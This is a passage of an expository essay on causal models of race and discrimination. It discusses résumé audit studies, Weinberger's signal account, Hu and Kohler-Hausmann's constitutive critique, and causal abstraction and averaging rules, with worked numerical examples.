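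An audit study sends employers a limited number of applications, so researchers can usually ignore this feedback, but not when they predict the results of a sweeping policy change. According to Weinberger, an experimenter can make a signal such as an applicant's name misleading within the experiment without making it less reliable outside, and the test depends on that outside reliability because employers respond to the name as they normally would.

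This is a good defence of small experiments, but it limits what they can predict. Suppose an audit finds that changing a name raises the callback rate from 8% to 11%. A law that removed names from every application in the country might not raise the rate for Black applicants by 3 points, since employers might start paying more attention to addresses or schools. Weinberger similarly thinks that causal analysis of race is most likely to succeed when the question is how particular people were treated in a well-defined local setting.

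### The same problem in economics

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. Lucas argued that equations estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when they learn of the new policy. For example, a central bank that lets prices rise unexpectedly may increase employment for a while, since wages lag behind prices and hiring becomes cheaper. If the bank does this every year, workers will expect it and ask for higher wages in advance, and the gain in employment will disappear.

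Lucas's followers responded by building models from things they expected to stay the same when policy changed, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Adding q to the admission equation is the same strategy, an attempt to find a deeper rule that the change does not alter. The constructivist objection goes further than the Lucas critique. Preferences may be a stable foundation for a model of inflation, but how much a woman wants to study mathematics is one of the things that the social meaning of sex is supposed to influence, so a modeller would have to explain those preferences rather than take them as given.

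The philosopher Clark Glymour linked intervention and invariance in the subtitle of a 2007 chapter, *Statistical Jokes and Social Effects: Intervention and Invariance in Social Relations*. Weinberger cites the chapter among works on whether anyone can manipulate variables such as race.

### When changing one person is already too much

It would be convenient if equations always held for one person and failed only for large groups. A case from the philosopher Alexander Prescott-Couch, which Weinberger retells, shows that they can fail for one person too. Georgina is a student with a large birthmark. Her classmates stigmatise her for it, and this distresses her. The obvious model is

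birthmark → stigmatisation → distress,

with no arrow from the birthmark straight to distress. According to this model, if the stigmatisation stays the same, removing the birthmark should make no difference to how distressed she is.

Now imagine that someone removes the birthmark and her classmates go on teasing her for having one. This would surely distress her in a different way, and perhaps to a different degree. Suppose her distress is 6 out of 10 when she is teased with the birthmark and 8 when she is teased without it. By the usual definition, the birthmark then has a direct effect of −2, as if having it reduced her distress.

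In *Explanation and Manipulation*, Prescott-Couch (2017) rejects the conclusion that the birthmark has a direct effect and blames the theory that implies it. Prescott-Couch argues that theories defining causal structure by the results of manipulation fail in the social sciences, partly because people are sensitive to conditions that seem abnormal to them. Another group of problem cases involves actions that cannot exist without institutional rules. Casting a vote seems to be one, since without electoral rules it would only be marking a piece of paper. Prescott-Couch thinks that theories based on laws can handle both kinds of case.

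Weinberger draws the milder lesson that someone who wants to know the social effects of a birthmark in ordinary life can ignore the strange scenario. This seems sensible for Georgina, because we can describe the ordinary cases without it. Some of the students her classmates tease have birthmarks, and students without birthmarks are not teased for having them.

Such cases are harder to set aside when a direct effect depends on them. Suppose an applicant to Berkeley attended a women's college, and an experimenter changes the sex on her form to male but leaves the rest of her file alone. The change affects only one person, so it does not alter q or the meaning of sex. But the file now looks like a mistake or a fraud. If the committee rejects the applicant for that reason, we learn how it treats suspicious files but very little about how it treats men.

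## Experiments that change a name or another cue

Researchers can avoid files that look like mistakes by inventing the whole application, so that nothing else in it contradicts the cue they change. Many audit studies of hiring use invented applications. The researchers send employers matched applications that differ in a cue of sex or race, usually the name, and compare the responses.

### Two experiments on hiring

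In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

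To choose the first names, the researchers searched Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 for names that were much more common in one group than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect a person with each name to be, and collected 30 answers per name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as Black.

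These are the percentages of applications that led to a callback:

| | White names | Black names | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 points |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 points |
| All résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 points |

An applicant with a white name needed about 10 applications to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculate that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. A better résumé helped applicants with white names more, and its benefit for those with Black names was small enough that it could be due to chance.

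About 83% of the advertisements in the earlier experiment produced no callback for anyone, so it couldn't show which employers discriminate. Kline, Rose and Walters applied to the same companies many times in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

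The gap varied a lot between companies, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly identify at most about one of them. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women, like the two departments with opposite biases in the admissions example.

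Both experiments measure only the first response to an application, not job offers or wages. Bertrand and Mullainathan add that some employers may not notice a name, and that people with distinctive names may not be typical of Black Americans. These points limit how far the results generalise, which is a separate question from what the experimenters changed.

### A signal of race

These experiments don't change anyone's race, and the applicants are fictitious. Race also stays the same in the sketch from which Kohler-Hausmann takes the title of her article. In 1984, on *Saturday Night Live*, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up and went about New York as "Mr. White". He was still Black, but the make-up changed how people saw him. A shopkeeper gave him a free newspaper, and a bank lent him $50,000 without collateral.

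Greiner and Rubin would say that such experiments change the perception of race, while Wasow and Sen would call a name one element of race. Weinberger thinks that a name is a signal, and explains the experiment in four steps:

1. Let C be the category (race), S the signal (the name) and Y the outcome (a callback).
2. Outside the experiment, S reliably tracks C. If C has the value c, S usually has the value s, and if C has the value c′, S usually has the value s′.
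3. The experimenter leaves C alone and changes S from s to s′, the value it would have if C were c′.
4. The rest of the application stays the same, so any change in Y is an effect of C along the path that runs through S.

Y(q, s) denotes the response to résumé q under name s. The experiment measures E[Y(q, s′)] − E[Y(q, s)], averaged over the résumés. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the difference in callback rates was 9.65% − 6.45% = 3.2 percentage points. If race could influence callbacks only through the name, this would be the total effect of race. For real applicants, it is the effect along one path, because race may also have influenced their schooling and work experience.

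An ordinary intervention on S would cut its connection with C, and an employer could infer nothing about race from a name with no connection to it. Weinberger's signal manipulation also cuts the connection for this one application, but it uses values that preserve the signal's meaning. The experiment can't show which values do that, so Bertrand and Mullainathan needed the birth records and the Chicago survey to find out.

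Researchers can measure the same effect with other signals, provided that those signals account for the whole path. Weinberger's example is a study of traffic stops by Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway. They compared the racial make-up of the drivers whom police stopped by day and by night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of the stops in daylight, that is evidence that officers take race into account. The comparison relies on a difference in whether officers can see the signal, not in how drivers look.

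The experiment does not need the counterfactual in step 3 about the name an applicant would have if her race were different. That counterfactual seems to bring back the problem step 3 was meant to avoid, and an invented applicant has no such name. The experiment requires only that some names are much more common among white people and that employers know this. The result then shows how employers respond to information about race, whether or not race is a cause of names. Weinberger similarly accepts that the relation between a category and its signals is not an ordinary causal one.

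### Royals and authentic paintings

Weinberger also applies this account to Kohler-Hausmann's island, where non-Royals step off the pavement for Royals. If they also step aside for a commoner with a borrowed cape and stick, rank affects behaviour on that pavement, even though the commoner's rank hasn't changed.

Weinberger claims that race is more than its signals, even if it is socially constructed, and uses a painting as an example. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a forgery that looks almost the same, and this preference is a social convention. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test the effect of authenticity on price, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. They would respond to the listing, but only because they care about who painted the picture and because listings are usually reliable. So authenticity matters because of a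 convention, but it is not the same as the listing.

The comparison between race and a painting's authenticity works well for names. Writing "Emily" at the top of a résumé doesn't make anyone white, even on most thick views of race. The comparison works less well for a neighbourhood or a way of speaking, which a thick constructionist may count as part of race. A painting's authenticity also depends on a past event, whereas there may be no such fact to settle a disputed case of race. Weinberger grants that race is vaguer than authenticity, but he thinks it is enough that people in a society treat race as a status a person has independently of any particular sign of it.

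He also suggests that discrimination may require an accurate perception of race. On that view, an employer who rejects a white applicant because he thinks she is Black has not racially discriminated against her. Nor would anyone suffer racial discrimination in a résumé experiment, because invented applicants have no race. Kline and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an employer who acts on an applicant's perceived race nominally breaks US law. Either way, the experiment is evidence of how employers treat real people with these names.

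### When there are too many signals to change

To use a signal, the experimenter has to know which other features of a person to change along with it. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman applying for jobs with identical résumés and identical skirts. Employers will probably react to the man's skirt, so identical clothing does not make the two equal in the employer's eyes. Dressing the man in a suit would address only the clothing, and people judge many other things differently in men and women, including how they speak, sit and laugh.

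Weinberger concedes that this can defeat the method, and gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election. After the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, some people wondered whether viewers would have thought it so close if the candidates' sexes had been reversed. In 2017, academics restaged the debate with a male actor as Clinton and a female actor as Trump, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original. They wondered why he smiled so much, and some found him effeminate.

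This doesn't show that Clinton's sex had done her no harm, because viewers judge a smile differently depending on who is smiling. Suppose that audiences give these ratings out of 10:

| | Smiles often | Rarely smiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 6 | 4 |
| Man | 4 | 7 |

The woman is rated 6. The man is rated 4 if he copies her smiles and 7 if he smiles as little as audiences expect of a man. Modularity holds here, since all four combinations of sex and smiling are possible and one fixed rule gives all four ratings. The difficulty is that both differences from the woman's rating could be called the effect of the candidate's sex, and they have opposite signs.

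If only one gesture is involved, a researcher can report both numbers. But a debate contains hundreds of words, gestures and tones of voice, and no one can list all those that viewers interpret in light of a candidate's sex. Weinberger says that asking how Clinton would have fared as a man then becomes almost the same as asking how society treats male and female politicians. He thinks that if the list of signals is endless, claims about discrimination have no clear causal meaning. He expects a similar problem with job interviews, where an employer may reject a Black candidate for an "inappropriate joke" that would have been acceptable from someone else.

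A résumé is much easier to control, because the employer sees only what is on the page. Even then, Weinberger says, experimenters can't use the method to find the boundary between race and class. They have to decide where it lies when they choose the names.

### Identical files with different meanings

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the difficulty arises even when only the name changes. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, they argue that seeing someone as Black or white brings beliefs and associations that shape how people interpret everything else about the person. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if a Black person did it.

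They illustrate this with an anthropologist, Ursula, visiting the society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. In one version the woman has a pointed hat and warts, and in the other a flat hat and no warts. Ursula records whether the viewers scream. She might say that the viewers saw the same behaviour twice and that only the woman's status as a witch differed. But they would probably say that they saw a witch casting a spell with a wand, and then an ordinary woman talking to herself and waving a branch.

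Researchers usually write the effect of perceived race on a prosecutor's decision as

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where D is the race that the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white) and X is everything else in the file, such as the number of earlier arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the comma makes D and X look like two separate things to which the prosecutor responds. They propose writing

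E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)].

DX is a single symbol, not a product. It stands for the record understood as belonging to someone the prosecutor sees as Black or as white. If the prosecutor believes that Black people are more likely to be arrested, a clean record may seem surprising for a Black arrestee and normal for a white one.

The new notation doesn't change any estimate. A researcher who swaps the names on 1,000 files and counts the charges will get the same number with either formula. The usual formula also allows prosecutors to respond differently to x depending on D, for any reason. So Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are correcting the description of the two files as the same in everything except race. The correction matters because researchers often rely on this description when they call the difference in charges discrimination.

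Their example of an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, shows why. Suppose a researcher worries that prosecutors associate Black arrestees with such places, and therefore puts Brownsville in both a Black and a white arrestee's file. Prosecutors may find it unexpected that the white arrestee was there but unremarkable that the Black arrestee was, in which case matching the location has introduced a new difference between the files.

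This is a good objection to saying that "all else" is equal. But the combination it describes is possible, since police do arrest white people in Brownsville. The experiment has a definite result, and people disagree about what to call that result.

### A study of prosecutors

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to a 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Gaebler and colleagues compared real arrests rather than altering files. The Black and white people they compared had the same charges and the same number of earlier arrests, and were similar in other ways. Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged the two groups at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging decisions in the place they studied.

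Gaebler and colleagues defended this conclusion but noted that their estimate covers discrimination only in the charging decision, not the accumulated effects of discrimination in arrests and other earlier stages. The estimate could also be wrong if the prosecutors knew something relevant that the data left out, but a sensitivity analysis suggested this risk was slight.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the first qualification assumes a thin view of race. They argue that earlier discrimination affects who gets arrested and also helps create the beliefs that prosecutors bring to a Black person's file, so no statistical method can remove it from the perception of race.

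This reply seems only partly successful. If prosecutors charged more Black arrestees because of such beliefs, the comparison would count those extra charges, wherever the beliefs came from. Gaebler and colleagues exclude only the influence of earlier discrimination on who is arrested and what is in the file.

A more serious problem is that the same criminal record in a file can reflect different conduct depending on the person's race. Suppose police make an arrest for half of the offences that Black people commit and a quarter of those that white people commit. Two earlier arrests then correspond to about four offences for a Black person and eight for a white person. A prosecutor who charges both at the same rate treats people with the same record equally, but doesn't treat people with the same conduct equally. To do that, she would charge white people more often than Black people who have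 the same record.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention another study, by Kohler-Hausmann, which found such a pattern for minor offences. The usual interpretation would be that prosecutors discriminated against white people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that one can't conclude this without first deciding how prosecutors ought to treat people with the same record, given what that record is likely to mean for each group. A thin constructionist can agree, since the point about arrests holds whether or not a person's risk of arrest is part of her race. Even if the objection is right, the finding about charging rates stands, but that finding doesn't show on its own that the prosecutors were fair.

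### What names and clothes convey

Researchers can test Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that beliefs about a person's race lead to other beliefs about that person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had also worried about class, compared the callback rate for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship.

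Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, describes evidence from the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis that makes this check harder to interpret. According to birth records, about 80% of girls named Bria are Black, and the same is true of girls named Tamika, but the mothers of girls named Bria are nearly four times as likely to have been to college. Fewer than 30% of the people Gaddis asked associated Bria with being Black, compared with almost 90% for Tamika. A researcher who chose Bria to rule out class would therefore also weaken the signal of race.

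Other traits can also influence perceived race. Rose cites an experiment in which people were more likely to classify the same face as white if it appeared with a suit and tie than with a janitor's overalls. Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, found something similar in the records of 330,000 Brazilian workers who had also stood for election, and whose skin tone could therefore be measured from official photographs. Among people with the same skin tone, employers were 10 percentage points more likely to record university graduates as white than people who had not finished high school. Employers disagreed about the same worker's race in about 20% of cases.

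This is a problem for a model in which perceived race and education are separate inputs to an employer's decision. If a degree changes the race that the employer perceives, adding one to a CV changes both inputs. A researcher could still draw an arrow from the degree to perceived race, but would then have to measure the strength of that effect.

### Measuring how much a cue changes perceived race

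Rose models this idea with a function r(X), which takes everything a decision-maker observes about a person, including skin colour, clothes and criminal record, and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how Black or white the person seems. The decision can depend on r(X) and also directly on X. Rose defines discrimination as a response to r(X), either from prejudice or because the decision-maker infers something else from perceived race. Since r(X) is calculated from X, researchers can't separate its influence from the direct influence of X without further assumptions.

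One solution is to use a cue that changes r but does not otherwise influence the decision. Rose calls this a racial instrument, and interprets the names in résumé experiments as an example. He proposes that researchers also measure how much each cue changes perceived race, which he calls the "first stage".

Suppose that 5% of people think an applicant with a certain white name is Black, compared with 30% for Bria and 90% for Tamika. Suppose also that employers call Bria back 1 percentage point less often than the applicant with the white name, and Tamika 3.4 points less often. Bria's name raises the share of people who think she is Black by 25 points, and Tamika's raises it by 85. Dividing each callback gap by the corresponding increase gives 1/0.25 = 4 points for Bria and 3.4/0.85 = 4 points for Tamika. Employers may therefore be responding to perceived race equally strongly in both cases,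 and Bria's smaller gap need not mean that her higher social class protects her.

The same reasoning applies when researchers control for other traits. Rose suggests that employers would see less racial difference between applicants named Emily and Latisha if both had graduated from Harvard with top honours in mathematics. In US survey data on 1,905 people, controlling for demographics, education and test scores reduced the wage gap between Black and white workers by about four-fifths. But the same controls also reduced the gap between the two groups in how often listeners took a recorded speaker to be Black, from 28 to 11 percentage points. Relative to this difference in speech, the wage gap fell by only about half.

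Sant'Anna and colleagues put the proposal into practice with skin tone. A one-standard-deviation increase in darkness went with 2.6% lower wages and made employers 11 percentage points more likely to record a worker as non-white. Dividing the first number by the second gives a wage penalty of about 23.5% for being perceived as non-white. For workers with similar demographic characteristics in the same firm and occupation, this method gave a penalty of 8.0%, while the ordinary comparison, which uses the race that employers recorded, gave 2.1%.

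Rescaling works only if the cue affects the outcome through perceived race alone. Sant'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false in their data, for example because employers could have preferences about skin tone itself. Names raise the same difficulty. If Tamika gets fewer callbacks partly because employers think she is poor, dividing by the first stage attributes that part to race. A thick constructionist may accept this, because on that view beliefs about poverty are part of perceiving race, but someone with a thin view will say the estimate mixes two causes. A survey of how people classify names can't resolve this disagreement.

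### Which conclusions depend on modularity

In an audit study, researchers don't need to assume modularity between race and other traits to show that employers respond to names, because they can print any name on any résumé and assign the names at random. They also don't need that assumption to conclude that employers treat applications from people with distinctively Black names worse than the same applications from people with distinctively white names. They need only assume that employers respond to real applications as they do to invented ones. Kohler-Hausmann denies that audit studies isolate the effect of race but still accepts them as evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade us because most people already believe that Black and white applicants with these credentials deserve the same response.

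To show that employers respond to race and not to class, an experiment needs perceived race to be something that can vary while employers' beliefs about class stay the same. A researcher could try to hold those beliefs constant by adding details about an applicant's background, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that employers may interpret those details differently for Black and white applicants.

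Dividing a total racial gap into direct and indirect effects also requires modularity. Suppose that 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants in a city have stronger résumés, and that employers respond as they did in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. They would call back 0.7 × 10.79% + 0.3 × 8.50% = 10.1% of white applicants and 0.3 × 6.70% + 0.7 × 6.19% = 6.3% of Black applicants, a gap of 3.8 percentage points.

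If the Black applicants kept their résumés but used white names, employers would call back 0.3 × 10.79% + 0.7 × 8.50% = 9.2% of them. The direct effect is therefore about 2.8 percentage points. This calculation is fairly reliable if only a few applicants change their names, because the experiment tested exactly this change.

To find the indirect effect, we imagine that Black applicants keep their names but are as likely to have strong résumés as white applicants. The callback rate would then be 0.7 × 6.70% + 0.3 × 6.19% = 6.5%, which makes the indirect effect only 0.2 percentage points. Any Black applicant could have a strong résumé, so the change is possible. But the calculation assumes that employers would still call back 6.70% of Black applicants with strong résumés if such applicants were more than twice as common. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment can't test that assumption, because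 their résumés were a tiny share of those that employers read.

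## Modelling race as a summary of finer-grained traits

An audit study can show that employers treat applicants named Emily better than applicants named Lakisha without settling what race is. The claim that Lakisha lost the callback because of her race goes further. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument suggests that no causal model can express this claim, because the model would have to contain race along with the names, schools and neighbourhoods that partly constitute it. Mossé and colleagues reply that this follows only if all the variables have to go into one model, a requirement they call the Single-Level Assumption and drop.

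### Two models instead of one

A modeller can explain the trained bird's pecking by the colour red or by the shade crimson, as long as the two are in separate models. Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way. A detailed model contains traits such as an applicant's ancestry, appearance, name, neighbourhood and schooling, with arrows from these traits to the employer's decision. A coarser model contains only race and the decision. Modularity only has to hold within each model, and race never appears in the same model as the traits that make it up, so nobody has to imagine changing one while holding the other fixed.

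Changing an applicant's race still requires changing some of her detailed traits. Mossé and colleagues regard this as harmless, because a summary should change when the things it summarises do. They define modularity as the condition that no intervention on one variable is itself an intervention on another. This is essentially independent settability, which doesn't guarantee that the equations stay the same, so mechanism invariance needs a separate defence.

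Mossé and colleagues think that other ways of saving causal models give up too much. A modeller who replaces race with perceived race meets the same problem, because how people perceive race is bound up with how they perceive names and schooling. Weinberger treats names as signals of race, not parts of it. Mossé and colleagues object that the modeller would then have to treat every trait that an experiment changes or holds fixed, including dress, schooling and line of work, as a signal too, which would leave nothing for race to consist of. This is a problem for a thick constructionist, but a thin constructionist could still say that race consists of ancestry and appearance.

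### Alignment and causal consistency

An alignment, written τ, maps the values of fine-grained variables to the values of a coarser variable. For the bird, it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. An alignment can also combine several variables into one or ignore some of them. For race, it might ignore an applicant's birthday and combine her ancestry, appearance and schooling. No single trait has to determine the category. If a person needed any two of three traits to belong to a category, changing her school would change her category only if she had exactly one of the other two.

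Anyone can write down an alignment between any two models, including one that sorts people by birthday. To be useful, it also has to be causally consistent. Let I be an intervention on the detailed model and τ(I) the corresponding intervention on the coarse one. P_low(I) and P_high(τ(I)) are the probabilities that result in each model. The alignment is causally consistent if, for every I,

τ(P_low(I)) = P_high(τ(I)).

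The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if intervening on the detailed traits and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the summary. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) traces one strict version of this idea, constructive abstraction, to a 2019 paper by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

Exact consistency is a strict condition, since every way of being white would have to lead to the same chance of a callback. Mossé and colleagues therefore also allow approximate consistency, which requires only that the two sides of the equation differ by less than a chosen amount ε.

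### Four applicants

Suppose there are only four kinds of applicant, who differ in ancestry and in whether they come from a rich or a poor neighbourhood. Under the alignment, two of these kinds count as white and two as Black. The table gives the callback rate for each kind at two employers.

| Profile | Employer A | Employer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White, rich neighbourhood | 10% | 10% |
| White, poor neighbourhood | 10% | 8% |
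| Black, rich neighbourhood | 6% | 6% |
| Black, poor neighbourhood | 6% | 2% |

At employer A, the alignment is causally consistent. Giving an applicant either white profile leads to a rate of 10%, and giving her either Black profile leads to a rate of 6%. The coarse model needs only these two numbers, and race has a single effect of 4 percentage points.

At employer B, the effect depends on which profiles one compares. It is 4 points between the two applicants from rich neighbourhoods and 6 between the two from poor ones. It is 8 if the white applicant comes from a rich neighbourhood and the Black applicant from a poor one, and 2 if the reverse is true. The instruction "change her race" could mean any of these comparisons, just as "raise the total cholesterol" could mean raising any kind of cholesterol.

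The coarse model could use 9% for white applicants and 4% for Black applicants, the midpoints of their rates. Each prediction would be within 2 points of the true rate, so the alignment is approximately consistent for any ε above 2 points. But subtracting one prediction from the other can compound their errors. The model gives an effect of 5 points, while the true difference between two profiles can be 3 points higher or lower.

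One remedy is to use more categories. Mossé and colleagues suggest that if gender-conforming and gender-nonconforming men receive very different treatment, a model that separates them will be more consistent. At employer B, though, exact consistency would take four categories, one for each profile, so the coarse model would be the same as the detailed one.

### The assumption behind an audit study

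For audit studies, Mossé and colleagues add a second alignment, which discards every trait that is not on the résumé. They assume that the employer responds only to what is on the page. Many different people could send the same résumé, so they link each one to the race most common among those people. Let r₁ be a résumé with a distinctively white name and r₂ the same résumé with a distinctively Black name. The study measures the effect of race if

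P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(r₁)) − P(callback | do(r₂)).

The experimenters measure the right-hand side, which was 3.2 percentage points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The left-hand side is the claim about race. The two sides are equal if both alignments are causally consistent, because then every way of changing an applicant's race has the same effect as changing the name.

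However, these assumptions can't both be exactly true in a study that finds a racial gap in callbacks. A few white people are called Jamal, and one of them could have the same résumé as a Black man called Jamal. An employer who responds only to the résumé must give both men the same chance of a callback. But if that chance depends only on race, each man must have the same chance as every other applicant of his race, so the two men's chances can be equal only if there is no racial gap.

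So the equation can only be approximate. Mossé and colleagues call their picture a simplification and note that one could instead link a résumé to both races, in proportion to how many people of each would send it. White men called Jamal are rare, so they hardly affect an average. But "the effect of race" is then an average over different kinds of people, with weights that someone has to choose.

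### Rules for averaging

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, sets out a family of such rules. Let y(w, v) and y(b, v) be the callback rates for white and Black applicants from neighbourhood v. The all-else-equal effect compares applicants from the same neighbourhood and then averages the differences, using one set of weights ρ(v) for both races:

the sum over v of [y(w, v) − y(b, v)] × ρ(v).

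The within-race effect averages over each race's own neighbourhoods before subtracting. With q_w(v) and q_b(v) for the shares of white and Black applicants who come from neighbourhood v, it is

the sum over v of y(w, v) × q_w(v), minus the sum over v of y(b, v) × q_b(v).

Suppose equal numbers of white and Black people apply to employer B, and that 80% of the white applicants but only 20% of the Black applicants come from rich neighbourhoods. Half of all applicants then come from rich neighbourhoods and half from poor ones, so the all-else-equal effect is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points. The within-race effect is (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 8%) − (0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2%) = 9.6% − 2.8% = 6.8 points. At employer A, both rules give 4 points, because neighbourhood doesn't affect callbacks there.

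The choice between the within-race rule and the all-else-equal rule can determine whether a study detects an effect. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on campaigning in Spanish and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate under the within-race rule, but detected no preference under the all-else-equal rule.

Mossé and colleagues add that averages are not morally neutral. They cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that anyone trying to understand discrimination against women should look at especially marginalised women, such as Black women, rather than at the average. They suggest that a modeller might use the geometric mean of the possible effects, or the largest effect. For employer B's four comparisons, the ordinary mean is 5 points, the geometric mean is about 4.4 and the largest is 8. The geometric mean seems an odd choice for Crenshaw's purpose, since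 it gives less weight to the worst treatment than the ordinary mean does.

### Objections to the two-model reply

The reply assumes that race has a finer-grained basis. Someone might object that race, class and gender partly make up one another, so there is no list of more basic traits. Mossé and colleagues answer that a modeller could treat race as one of the traits behind gender in one study, and gender as one of the traits behind race in another. They also doubt that their opponents are sceptical about listing the constituents. That seems right about Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, since their proposed constitutive diagrams would show how these constituents combine.

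A more direct objection is that the outcome may itself be part of race. If being turned down for jobs is part of what it is to be Black, a coarse model with an arrow from race to callbacks again contains a category and one of its constituents. But an employer's decision can't be part of the race an applicant has when she applies, because it comes later. This answer works for a single decision but less well for an outcome such as lifetime earnings, which builds up over years in which, on a view like Taylor's, the person's employment is part of her race. A modeller could give each year its own variables, so that race this year affects work next year, but would then have to accept that a person's race may depend partly on her past treatment.

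The alignment may also change with the population. If Black and white families came to live in the same neighbourhoods, address would no longer indicate race, and a thick constructionist might remove it from the alignment. An alignment could describe one society at one time. Changing a single applicant would then not affect it, but a sweeping reform might require a new alignment and a new coarse model. A modeller can't work these out in advance from the definition of causal consistency, so predictions about large reforms are no more reliable than they were with one model.

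Kohler-Hausmann might object that this still gives a causal explanation where a constitutive one is needed. One could respond by distinguishing the effects of belonging to a category from the effects of the norms that make up the category.

Suppose police ticket 30% of the white drivers and 50% of the Black drivers they stop for speeding, and would ticket 50% of both without the norm of leniency towards white people. If a white driver who avoided a ticket had been Black while the norm stayed in place, his risk of a ticket would have been 20 percentage points higher. His risk would also have been 20 points higher if he had still been white but the norm had not existed, though this changes society rather than him. Both comparisons are causal, so a modeller can state part of what Kohler-Hausmann means by a constitutive explanation as a claim about the effects of norms. But neither comparison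 explains why favouring white drivers is unjust, which she thinks an account of discrimination must do.

Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible alignment for gender would be even approximately consistent across settings. They suggest that a broad explanation of social life might need a different standard of consistency from a local explanation. Consistency is also a concern for race. Kline and colleagues found large differences between companies, so a coarse model that works for one employer may give the wrong number for another.

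### Tolbert's case for agnosticism

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert argues in *Causal Agnosticism About Race* (2024) that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on any causal hypothesis with many unmeasured confounders, and that every hypothesis about race causing some outcome has many such confounders. Tolbert concludes that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on all these hypotheses about race, though race might still be a cause. Tolbert uses "confounding" broadly, to include failures of positivity and variables that stand for several different things.

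Positivity fails if, for example, every Black family in a city is poor and every white family is rich. Nobody can then tell from the city's records whether poor health follows from race or from poverty. Tolbert gives the American South under slavery and India under the caste system as examples of societies that made such gaps almost inevitable. Tolbert grants that the United States today has rich Black neighbourhoods and poor white ones, though very few in some places.

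Tolbert turns this into a dilemma for Haslanger, who holds that societies create races by placing groups in a hierarchy. The more rigid the hierarchy, the fewer members of the lower group hold privileged positions, and the harder it is to learn what race causes. But on Haslanger's view, anyone who denies the hierarchy to make the research easier also denies that there are races. Tolbert concludes that there is a scientific reason, in addition to the moral one, to reduce inequality, for instance through reparations, because doing so would create more overlap between groups.

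One could reply that poverty is a result of race, so a researcher who wants the total effect of race should not control for it and does not need the missing combinations. Tolbert answers that, on Haslanger's view, poverty also helps to create and maintain race, so the influence runs both ways. But this seems to confuse how the category arose with how a person came to belong to it. The poverty of earlier generations may have helped to create the category, but a particular woman's poverty at forty did not make her Black at birth. Researchers can also get around some gaps in the records by experiment. In an audit study, for example, they can write a résumé that combines a Black name with any school or job.

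Tolbert's other argument is that racial categories group together people in very different circumstances. In American income data, "Black" includes recent Nigerian immigrants, many of them highly educated because immigration policy selects for education. It also includes descendants of enslaved people, whose families had far less chance to build wealth. A single figure for the effect of being Black on income would mix the two groups. Tolbert expects ancestry, immigration history and wealth to have more stable effects, but these would be effects of the components rather than of race.

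Employer B is a small example of the same problem. All four comparisons favour the white applicant, by between 2 and 8 percentage points, so we know that being Black lowers the chance of a callback there, even though we don't know which number to call the effect of race. If the employer called back 9% of Black applicants from rich neighbourhoods instead of 6%, those applicants would do better than white applicants from poor ones, and whether being Black lowers the chance of a callback would depend on the comparison. Withholding judgement on that question would then be justified, but variation in the size of the effect isn't enough to justify it.

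### Finding categories from their effects

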